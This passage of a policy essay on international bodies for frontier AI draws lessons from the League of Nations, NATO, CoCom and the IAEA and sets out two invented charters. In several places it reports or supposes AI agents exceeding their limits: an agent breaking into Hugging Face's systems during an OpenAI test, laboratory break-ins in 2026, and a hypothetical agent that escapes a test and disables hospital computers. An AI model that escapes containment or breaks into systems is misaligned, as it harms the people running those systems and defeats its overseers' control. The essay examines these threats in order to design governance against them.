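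He makes a more serious argument by quoting the journalist Josef Joffe, who says that collective security requires the commitment to peace it is meant to create. The institution is unnecessary when everyone shares that commitment and fails when they don't. The American Foreign Relations encyclopedia makes a similar point, and adds that the great powers have always kept a way out of their promises. Italy's case only partly fits this argument. Almost every League member agreed that Italy was the aggressor, and about 50 accepted some losses to punish it, but they were unwilling to risk a war and lacked the cooperation of an essential supplier. An institution can help with smaller obstacles, as the League tried to do by sharing the losses, but it can't make an unwilling government fight.

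Deterrence makes the comparison harder still, because an alliance that prevents every attack leaves no case to count. Suppose that without NATO there had been a 1 per cent chance each year of a Soviet attack on Western Europe. The chance of 40 years of peace would then have been 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been about 13 per cent. Forty years of peace is therefore strong evidence for NATO only if the Soviet Union was likely to attack, and historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders intended.

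Bodies that police their members also have successes that are hard to see. Some governments probably never started a weapons programme because they expected inspectors to find it. Lagon credits NATO with preventing wars, so a fair comparison would credit the IAEA with deterring weapons programmes. The cases of Italy, North Korea and Iran are well known because something went wrong, and a list of such cases makes policing look worse than it is.

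A good compliance record may also mean that the promise was easy to keep, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned. Duffield gives the example of American and Soviet arms treaties, which rarely made either side change its plans much. NATO's promise was easy to keep because it let each ally choose its own response. An AI alliance with an equally loose promise could have a perfect record even if its members never did anything difficult for one another.

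### Which lessons carry over to AI

Enforcement in these cases took weeks or years, and many AI breaches would be over sooner. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, for instance, could exceed the MIRI agreement's training ceiling in about a day, and a ceiling a hundred times higher in about four months. If members learned of the run on its first day and acted as quickly as the League, their sanctions would come long after the run passed the lower ceiling but before it passed the higher one. If they acted as slowly as CoCom or the IAEA, the sanctions would come after it had passed both.

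Members could save time by agreeing on penalties before anybody broke a rule. For example, if a laboratory was found to have started a forbidden run, chip deliveries to it could stop automatically until members voted to resume them. The accused country's friends would then have to defend it openly instead of just delaying a decision. Automatic penalties would be dangerous if inspectors often raised false alarms, so they should be easy to reverse, which would allow a two-week halt in deliveries but rule out bombing a data centre.

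Italy announced its advance into Ethiopia, but whoever is responsible for an AI attack may not admit it. In 2001 the NATO allies waited three weeks for confirmation that the September 11 attacks had come from abroad. Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and several days passed before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. An alliance that treated such a break-in as hostile during those days might have prepared to retaliate against an outsider for an accident in a member's laboratory. A coalition formed only to defend its members against AI attacks would therefore still need a way to investigate them.

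Punishment also can't undo some breaches. The Soviets kept their milling machines, and a thief would keep a stolen model. Penalties are still worth having because they discourage other companies from selling chips or neglecting security. But a body that relied on them alone would have to accept the first loss, which could be very serious if the stolen model helped someone build a biological weapon.

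An AI coalition would have one advantage over the League, which had no control over American oil. The United States and its partners make most of the equipment needed to train frontier systems, so a chip embargo could hurt more than the sanctions on Italy did if all the suppliers took part. The League's plan for replacing lost trade is worth copying, since an embargo would cost Dutch machine makers and Taiwanese chipmakers far more than it would cost most other members. But an excluded country could still use Chinese open-weight models, much as Italy could still buy American oil.

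The Toshiba case suggests that it is easier to punish a friendly country's companies than its government. Congress penalised companies and left the alliance with Japan intact, while the Japanese government improved its controls to limit the damage. The members of an AI body could bar a careless laboratory from their markets without expelling its government. This works less well if they depend on the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company employed about 500 people in Orange County, California, so a wider ban on its products could have put Americans out of work. Shutting out the maker of an AI model that hospitals and banks used every day would do much more harm at home.

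None of these bodies punished its strongest member. The IAEA's Board had no power to penalise the United States for leaving the nuclear deal with Iran, and Congress could penalise Japanese and Norwegian companies on CoCom's behalf because the United States was strong enough. An AI body would probably also depend on American power. It could use that power against a chip smuggler in a small member state, but the break-ins of 2026 began in American laboratories, and no ally has as much leverage over the United States as the United States had over Japan.

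## How governments choose a mandate and keep it within limits

Governments usually know before they sign which members they will never be able to punish, and they write the mandate accordingly. They also have to decide who may join, who can block a decision and how a dissatisfied member can leave. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, a 2001 article by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, argues that states make these choices deliberately to solve particular problems, so different problems should lead to different designs.

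### Problems and features

The article covers four kinds of problem. Enforcement is hard when states gain a lot by cheating. Distribution is hard when several agreements would benefit everyone but states disagree about which to choose. Numbers matter because large groups bargain slowly and their members are often unequal. Finally, states may be uncertain about what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works.

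Governments respond by adjusting five features of an institution: its membership, its scope (the issues it covers), its centralisation (the tasks one body performs for all members, from collecting data to judging disputes), control over its decisions, and its flexibility when circumstances change. Koremenos and her co-authors propose 16 conjectures linking problems to these features. The table groups the conjectures by problem and adds an example from frontier AI.

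| Problem | Example in frontier AI | Expected design |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating pays well | A secret training run could bring a military lead | Restricted membership, wider scope, more centralisation |
| States disagree about who should gain | A training ceiling costs the leading state most | Wider membership, wider scope, more flexibility |
| Many states, unequal in power | Two countries have about 90 per cent of AI compute | More centralisation, wider scope, less flexibility, and less control for each state, though the biggest contributors get more than the rest |
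| Uncertainty about behaviour | Small hidden clusters are hard to find | More centralisation |
| Uncertainty about others' aims | A rival's promise may be sincere or a way to buy time | Restricted membership |
| Uncertainty about the world | Nobody knows how much computation makes a system dangerous | More centralisation, stronger vetoes, more flexibility |

Koremenos and colleagues measure how hard enforcement is by how much a state must value the future before it will keep an agreement. Suppose a state gets *R* in every period while all comply, *T* in the one period when it cheats, and *P* in each period after that, because the others have stopped cooperating. Let *d* be what a benefit in the next period is worth to it compared with the same benefit now. In the standard version of this game, the state complies if

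*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, *d* has to be at least 0.5, and most governments could probably value the future that much. If cheating brought a military lead that raised *T* to 20, *d* would have to be at least about 0.89. A government facing an election or a war might well value the future less than that.

### Small clubs and broad bodies

The most important conjecture for frontier AI is that harder enforcement problems favour restricted membership. One reason is that members of larger groups are more tempted to let others carry the burden. Another is that a club can reserve its benefits for members who contribute their share. A third comes from work by Downs and Rocke on treaties with an unreliable party. If three states agree on a training ceiling and one keeps breaking it, the other two can punish the offender only by also suspending the ceiling between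 themselves, so they might have done better with a treaty that left the third state out.

The conjecture about club benefits depends on members being able to exclude outsiders. Members of an AI body can deny outsiders chips, access to models and a promise of military help, but not the safety that comes from careful laboratories, because outsiders also benefit when no AI agent escapes. The conjecture therefore fits a defensive coalition or an embargo better than a set of containment rules.

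Unlike enforcement problems, distribution problems favour a large membership. A government that worries about falling behind one particular rival may worry less in a larger group, where that rival's gains are only one consideration among several. More members also allow more trades. Koremenos and colleagues recognise that a body can't be both small enough for enforcement and broad enough for distribution, and suggest using a different feature for each problem. For AI, a small group could agree on the ceiling and then widen the scope of the deal to compensate those who lose by it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

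Their conjectures on vetoes and flexibility also conflict for AI. Uncertainty about the technology is a reason to let each state block decisions it fears and to let members revise the rules often. But a body with many members has reason to limit both, because 100 governments might otherwise never finish negotiating. A body could keep vetoes for changes to its basic powers and let a technical committee revise test methods by majority vote.

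### How well the framework has held up

*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reviewed eight studies by other scholars that compared the conjectures with particular institutions. Nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures, but all three studies that tested the link between enforcement and restricted membership went against it. The review adds that states rarely expel anyone from an international institution, so the threat of exclusion is less effective than the theory assumed.

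One of the three studies, by Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, concerned pollution. If factories in Germany pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, an agreement that leaves Germany out is useless. Accidents in frontier AI laboratories are similar, because other countries might suffer from accidents in the United States or China, and a club without those two would exclude the main sources of the problem. Mitchell and Keilbach found that strong victims prefer to threaten sanctions, while weak ones have to offer rewards. Most middle powers are weak in this sense, so offering rewards such as open markets or reliable supplies of chip-making equipment is a more realistic plan than punishing the United States.

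Restricted membership seems to reduce uncertainty about what other states want. In his study of NATO's expansion, Andrew Kydd found that strict entry conditions showed which applicants were serious and made expansion less alarming to Russia, since an alliance with aggressive plans would have admitted more countries on easier terms. An AI coalition could try to reassure China in the same way, by admitting only states that accept inspection of their laboratories.

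The conjectures about uncertainty did best, with support in 13 of 14 tests. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect their interest in uncertainty, which led them to write more conjectures about it. Eight studies are also a small sample, and their authors chose which conjectures to discuss. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that a body for a fast-changing technology needs ways to gather information and revise its rules.

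Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, raised a more basic objection. He pointed out that the framework has no explicit place for states' interests, devotes only one paragraph to differences in their capabilities, and leaves out institutions that strong states impose on others. Six of the eight studies involved disputes over who should gain, which is where earlier research had found power most important. The omission is serious for AI because the US Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5 set the terms of access for every other country without any joint design. Because the framework covers negotiated choices, it can help governments that already want a common body to design one, but not to predict whether the most powerful state will allow it.

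### Three routes to a founding text

A founding text could come from negotiations at the United Nations, from a small group such as the G7, or from an agreement between the United States and China. Which governments can block it depends on the route.

The UN General Assembly can vote to open negotiations or create a new forum, and no state has a veto there. But negotiators often work by consensus, which lets any determined government hold up the text. The Assembly's resolutions also don't bind governments, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the United States and China could lose every vote and still keep inspectors out by not joining. A mandate that relied on the Security Council for sanctions would also face vetoes there.

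A G7-type group is faster, which *International AI Institutions* attributes to its members' views already being fairly close. In 2023 the G7 produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Each member can block a decision, so the United States has an effective veto in the G7, whereas it can be outvoted in the General Assembly. China is not a member and would have no reason to feel bound by the group's decisions. This route suits a mandate to defend allies against outside threats, provided the United States wants one.

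An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute with only two signatures, and either government could stop it. A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. American governments increasingly avoid this by making non-binding agreements, as *International AI Institutions* notes, but a later president can drop those just as easily. Countries such as the Netherlands and Japan could not block the deal, but they could weaken it by supplying equipment to developers elsewhere, so the two powers would eventually need their help.

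The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests combining the routes. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before a disarmament committee that included smaller states. The other members won additions, including regular reviews and an initial term of 25 years, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. If the American and Chinese officials now discussing AI incidents ever agreed on limits, they could take a joint draft to the UN in the same way. Other countries would have some influence over the text, and the two states that matter most would already have accepted its core.

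The countries that write an international body's founding text gain a lasting advantage. Koremenos and colleagues point out that Japan and Germany still lacked permanent seats on the UN Security Council more than half a century after they were left out. A country that expects to become important in AI should care a great deal about the voting rules in a new body's founding text, even if it has little to inspect yet.

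### Clauses that limit a mandate

States are wary of international agencies partly because they fear an agency will expand its authority over time. They limit that authority with clauses, each of which prevents some abuse or failure but makes the agency less useful in another way.

| Clause | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and capability thresholds | Officials extend the rules to harmless systems or unrelated policies | Dangerous systems just outside the definition escape the rules |
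| Triggers for action | Members act on a rumour, or ignore a real emergency | Members may have no joint response to an event nobody foresaw |
| Voting rules and vetoes | A majority uses the body against a minority | One state can protect itself or a friend |
| Consent to inspection | Rivals use inspections to harass a country or steal secrets | The host gains time to hide evidence |
| Confidentiality | Inspectors leak designs or the locations of data centres | Other governments and the public can't check the findings |
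| Budget limits | The agency grows without members' approval | A large contributor can starve it of money |
| Withdrawal | A state is trapped in a body that has changed its purpose | A state can take the benefits and leave before it has to pay |
| Review dates | Rules outlive the technology they were written for | Every review lets members reopen the whole bargain |

Scope can be geographical as well as technical. The North Atlantic Treaty covers attacks on members' territory in Europe and North America, and on their islands in the Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 therefore did not oblige Britain's allies to fight. An AI defence pact would need an equivalent rule for servers. Without one, if a British hospital kept its records in a data centre in a non-member country, lawyers could argue for weeks about whether an attack on the data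 centre was an attack on Britain.

In rules for approving inspections, the default often matters more than the size of the majority required. In the MIRI agreement, one objection is enough to stop a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it within 12 hours. The Council can still stop a frivolous request, but a suspected state would need many allies to stop a serious one. This would probably be the most valuable clause to copy for AI, and the hardest to persuade the United States and China to accept.

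Members can learn the result of an inspection even under strict confidentiality. Inspectors could give all members a short finding, such as "the laboratory exceeded the ceiling", and keep the supporting records under seal at the site. If the accused government disputed the finding, a panel that both sides had approved in advance could open the records.

A small budget can weaken a mandate that is strong on paper. Duffield distinguishes the authority to do a task from the capability to do it. An agency might have the right to examine any training run but employ only six engineers who could understand one. AI companies pay such engineers very well, so a budget that covered only ordinary civil-service salaries could limit inspection as effectively as a veto. Members could protect the agency by approving its budget for several years at once, though they would then find it harder to stop waste.

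The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it with one day left. In 2003 it announced its departure and argued that it had only that one day left to wait. An AI treaty should restart the full notice period when a state resumes a suspended withdrawal. It could also require a departing state to keep any chips it obtained as a member under inspection, so that no state could join to stockpile chips and then leave.

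An escape clause lets a member with a temporary problem set aside a rule without withdrawing. One might let a country under attack exceed a training ceiling for 60 days to build defensive tools. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, who contributed to the Rational Design project, showed that such clauses have to place a burden on the governments that use them, or governments will invoke them whenever a rule is inconvenient. The country under attack could have to admit extra inspectors for those 60 days and share the resulting tools with other members.

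Review dates have to match the speed of the technology. The Antarctic Treaty allowed changes only by unanimous consent for its first 30 years, after which a state could press for changes by majority. That gave governments time to learn how the agreement worked, but 30 years would be far too long for AI. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to cover systems of the same ability. Members could write a schedule of automatic changes into the treaty and use reviews to correct it. Governments that wanted to renegotiate the whole treaty would then have less leverage, because the rules would keep adjusting if talks failed.

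### Two model charters

The short charters in this table are invented. They show how much depends on whether a mandate is directed at outside threats or at members' conduct, and on the exact wording of its clauses.

| Article | Defence charter (outward-facing) | Conduct charter (inward-facing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task | Protect members from AI-enabled attacks by outsiders | Make sure members' laboratories test and contain any system they train with more than 10²⁵ operations |
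| 2. Trigger | Members agree unanimously that an attack came from outside | A laboratory loses control of a system, and its government tells the other members within 72 hours |
| 3. Response | Each member gives the help it thinks necessary | Inspectors arrive within 24 hours of the report. Two-thirds of the other members can order a pause and, if the government ignores it, stop chip deliveries to the laboratory for 30 days |
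| 4. Standing duties | Share threat research, and sell no advanced chips to countries on a list that members agree unanimously | Follow common containment standards and admit inspectors twice a year |
| 5. Limits | No inspection of members | No inspection of military systems, and no copying of models |

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a laboratory test in one member country (the host) on a Friday night and disables hospital computers in another (the victim). The laboratory doesn't notice until Wednesday.

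Under the defence charter, the victim knows by Saturday that an AI agent has broken in, but not where it came from. Other members can share what they know about similar attacks, and friendly governments may send experts on their own initiative. The joint promise of help applies only once all members, including the host, agree that the attacker is an outsider. On Wednesday the laboratory recognises the agent as its own, and the promise lapses. Nobody can inspect the laboratory or order it to stop testing. The charter has no rule on whether the laboratory must keep its logs or pay for the damage.

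If members had wrongly decided on Sunday that a hostile state was responsible, each could have given whatever help it thought necessary, including a counterattack on that state. The charter has no standard of proof for such a finding and no procedure for withdrawing one.

The conduct charter gives the victim more, but slowly. It does not specify whether the 72 hours start when the laboratory loses control or when it notices. If the 72 hours start on Wednesday, the victim may hear nothing from the host until Saturday, eight days after the attack began. Inspectors then have a day to reach the laboratory, where they examine its logs and find out whether it followed the containment standards. The other members vote on whether to order a pause. If the host ignores the order, they stop the laboratory's chip deliveries for 30 days.

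Meanwhile, nobody has a duty to help the hospitals. The host could also keep the inspectors out by saying that the agent was part of a military project. To prevent this, the charter could exempt only projects that a government had registered as military before the accident. Even then, the charter would provide no remedy for harm done by a real military project, which might be the most dangerous kind.

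**A non-member releases a dangerous open model.** A company in a non-member country publishes the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into power-grid software. Three weeks later, criminals use it to black out a city in a member country.

Publishing the model doesn't trigger the defence charter, because it isn't an attack. Members can still test the model under their duty to share threat research, and warn electricity companies about the flaws it can find. That is probably the most useful thing anyone could do in those three weeks. If all members agree, they can also add the company's country to the chip list, though this won't remove copies already downloaded.

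After the blackout, the response depends on where the criminals live. If they are abroad, members can agree that the attack came from outside and help the victim. If they live in the victim's country, the charter's condition for a response isn't met, even though the model and the damage are the same. Members also have no rule to stop their cloud companies from renting out computers to run the model.

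Under the conduct charter, members can do even less. The foreign company is outside their jurisdiction, and their rules cover only systems that members' laboratories train, so a member's cloud company can legally offer the foreign model to its customers. Inspectors may know how to test the model but have no mandate to do so. Members' laboratories still have to follow rules that their foreign competitor ignores, and some will ask their governments to relax those rules.

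Each body's charter would work better if it included some of the other body's tasks. The defence charter needs to provide for a team that can examine any member's laboratory records when the origin of an attack is unclear. The conduct charter needs a promise of emergency help and a rule barring cloud companies from running any model that has failed the common tests, whoever trained it.

### How mandates change after founding

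Members can also add tasks long after they sign, especially when the original danger fades. Many scholars expected NATO to collapse after the Cold War for lack of an enemy. Wallander and Keohane used its survival to explain why some alliances adapt and others disappear. They argued that an alliance can turn into a body for managing risks among its members under three conditions. Threats must give way to less deliberate dangers, the alliance must have well-established rules and staff, and some of those rules must already have dealt with tensions among members.

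They called rules "portable" if members could use them for a new purpose. Their example from outside politics is the March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money to fight polio. After a vaccine largely solved that problem, the charity turned to birth defects, because it could use its fundraising skills for another cause. CoCom's practices, by contrast, were useful mainly for denying goods to the Soviet bloc, and it closed after the bloc disappeared.

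NATO had more to build on, because it had long had to reassure its members about West Germany and its officials were used to sharing defence plans and consulting one another. In 1990 and 1991 its leaders declared that the countries of the former Warsaw Pact were partners, not adversaries, and invited them to regular consultations. From 1993 NATO aircraft enforced a ban on flights over Bosnia, and NATO later led a peacekeeping force there. In 1994 it began the Partnership for Peace, a programme that offered joint training and more openness about military budgets. Russia and 25 other countries had joined by 1996.

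NATO's members took on most of these tasks without amending the treaty. They could do so because they decided by consensus, so no government had to accept a task it opposed. Consensus is a fairly good safeguard against an organisation expanding its own mandate, but it doesn't protect outsiders, who get no vote, or citizens whose parliaments had approved a narrower purpose. An AI body could require each national parliament to approve a new task, or let the task lapse after three years unless members renewed it.

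In 1999, Wallander and Keohane hoped that NATO might one day admit a democratic Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO again concentrated on defending its members against Russia. It could do this quickly because it had kept its mutual defence promise and its military command while taking on other work. A body that changes its mandate should therefore be slow to give up its original purpose.

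An AI coalition should include some rules for its own members from the beginning. A coalition that only withheld chips from China would have little left to do if relations improved, and would probably close as CoCom did. One that had also developed containment standards and a common way to investigate accidents could offer these to new members, perhaps including China. Such rules would also be useful in the meantime, because members' own laboratories have already caused accidents.

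Turning an inspection agency into a defence alliance would be harder. During the war in Bosnia, UN peacekeepers negotiated ceasefires and delivered relief, but they had no practice in forcing armies to stop fighting, and the mission failed when that became necessary. Inspectors who can read an AI training log would not know how to defend a power grid during an attack. If they tried to learn by working with a government's enemies, that government would stop admitting them.

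### One body or two

A combined body would have advantages in the case of the escaped agent. The same investigators could trace the attack whether it came from a member's laboratory or a hostile state, and members would not lose days arguing about which organisation should handle it. The body could both help the hospitals and pause the laboratory's tests. If one danger faded, it could move staff to the other.

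The main weakness of combining policing and defence in one body is membership. A body that polices frontier laboratories needs both the United States and China, as the pollution case suggests. A body for mutual defence can hardly include both, because each sees the other as a likely attacker and would not reveal weaknesses in its own networks. Combining the tasks would also make each depend on the other. Koremenos and colleagues warn that when states link issues, a failure on one can make the others fail too. A quarrel over a cyberattack could then end laboratory inspections when both governments needed them most.

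The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a broader case for several bodies. It predicts that AI governance will consist of overlapping institutions with different members, none with authority over the others. Governments could then invite everyone to discuss the science while keeping sensitive work within a small group, and make progress without waiting for a single large treaty. The paper also describes the drawbacks. Separate bodies can leave gaps or duplicate one another's work, and a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another or set up a rival.

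The escaped agent would fall into one of those gaps. If the victim belonged only to the defence body and the host only to the conduct body, neither body could deal with the whole case. The Carnegie Endowment recommends agreeing on shared principles early, which would help, but officials in an emergency would need something more specific. The two bodies could share a definition of an incident and a small investigation team. The team would report only where an attack came from, and each body would decide how to respond under its own rules.

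The two charters should also specify which duty comes first when the two conflict. The governments that planned the North American Free Trade Agreement made sure it conformed to the world trade rules they had already accepted. Members of an AI defence pact could similarly promise that nothing in it would excuse them from containment rules or inspections under a wider treaty. Without such a promise, an ally could hide a dangerous training run from inspectors by calling it a contribution to the common defence.

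If the members were all close allies, one body would probably be better than two, because they could share secrets and avoid paying for a second organisation. But if rivals have to join, two bodies with a shared investigation team look more workable. The United States and China would still have to trust that team with evidence from their laboratories, so its first investigators might have to come from countries that neither regards as an opponent.
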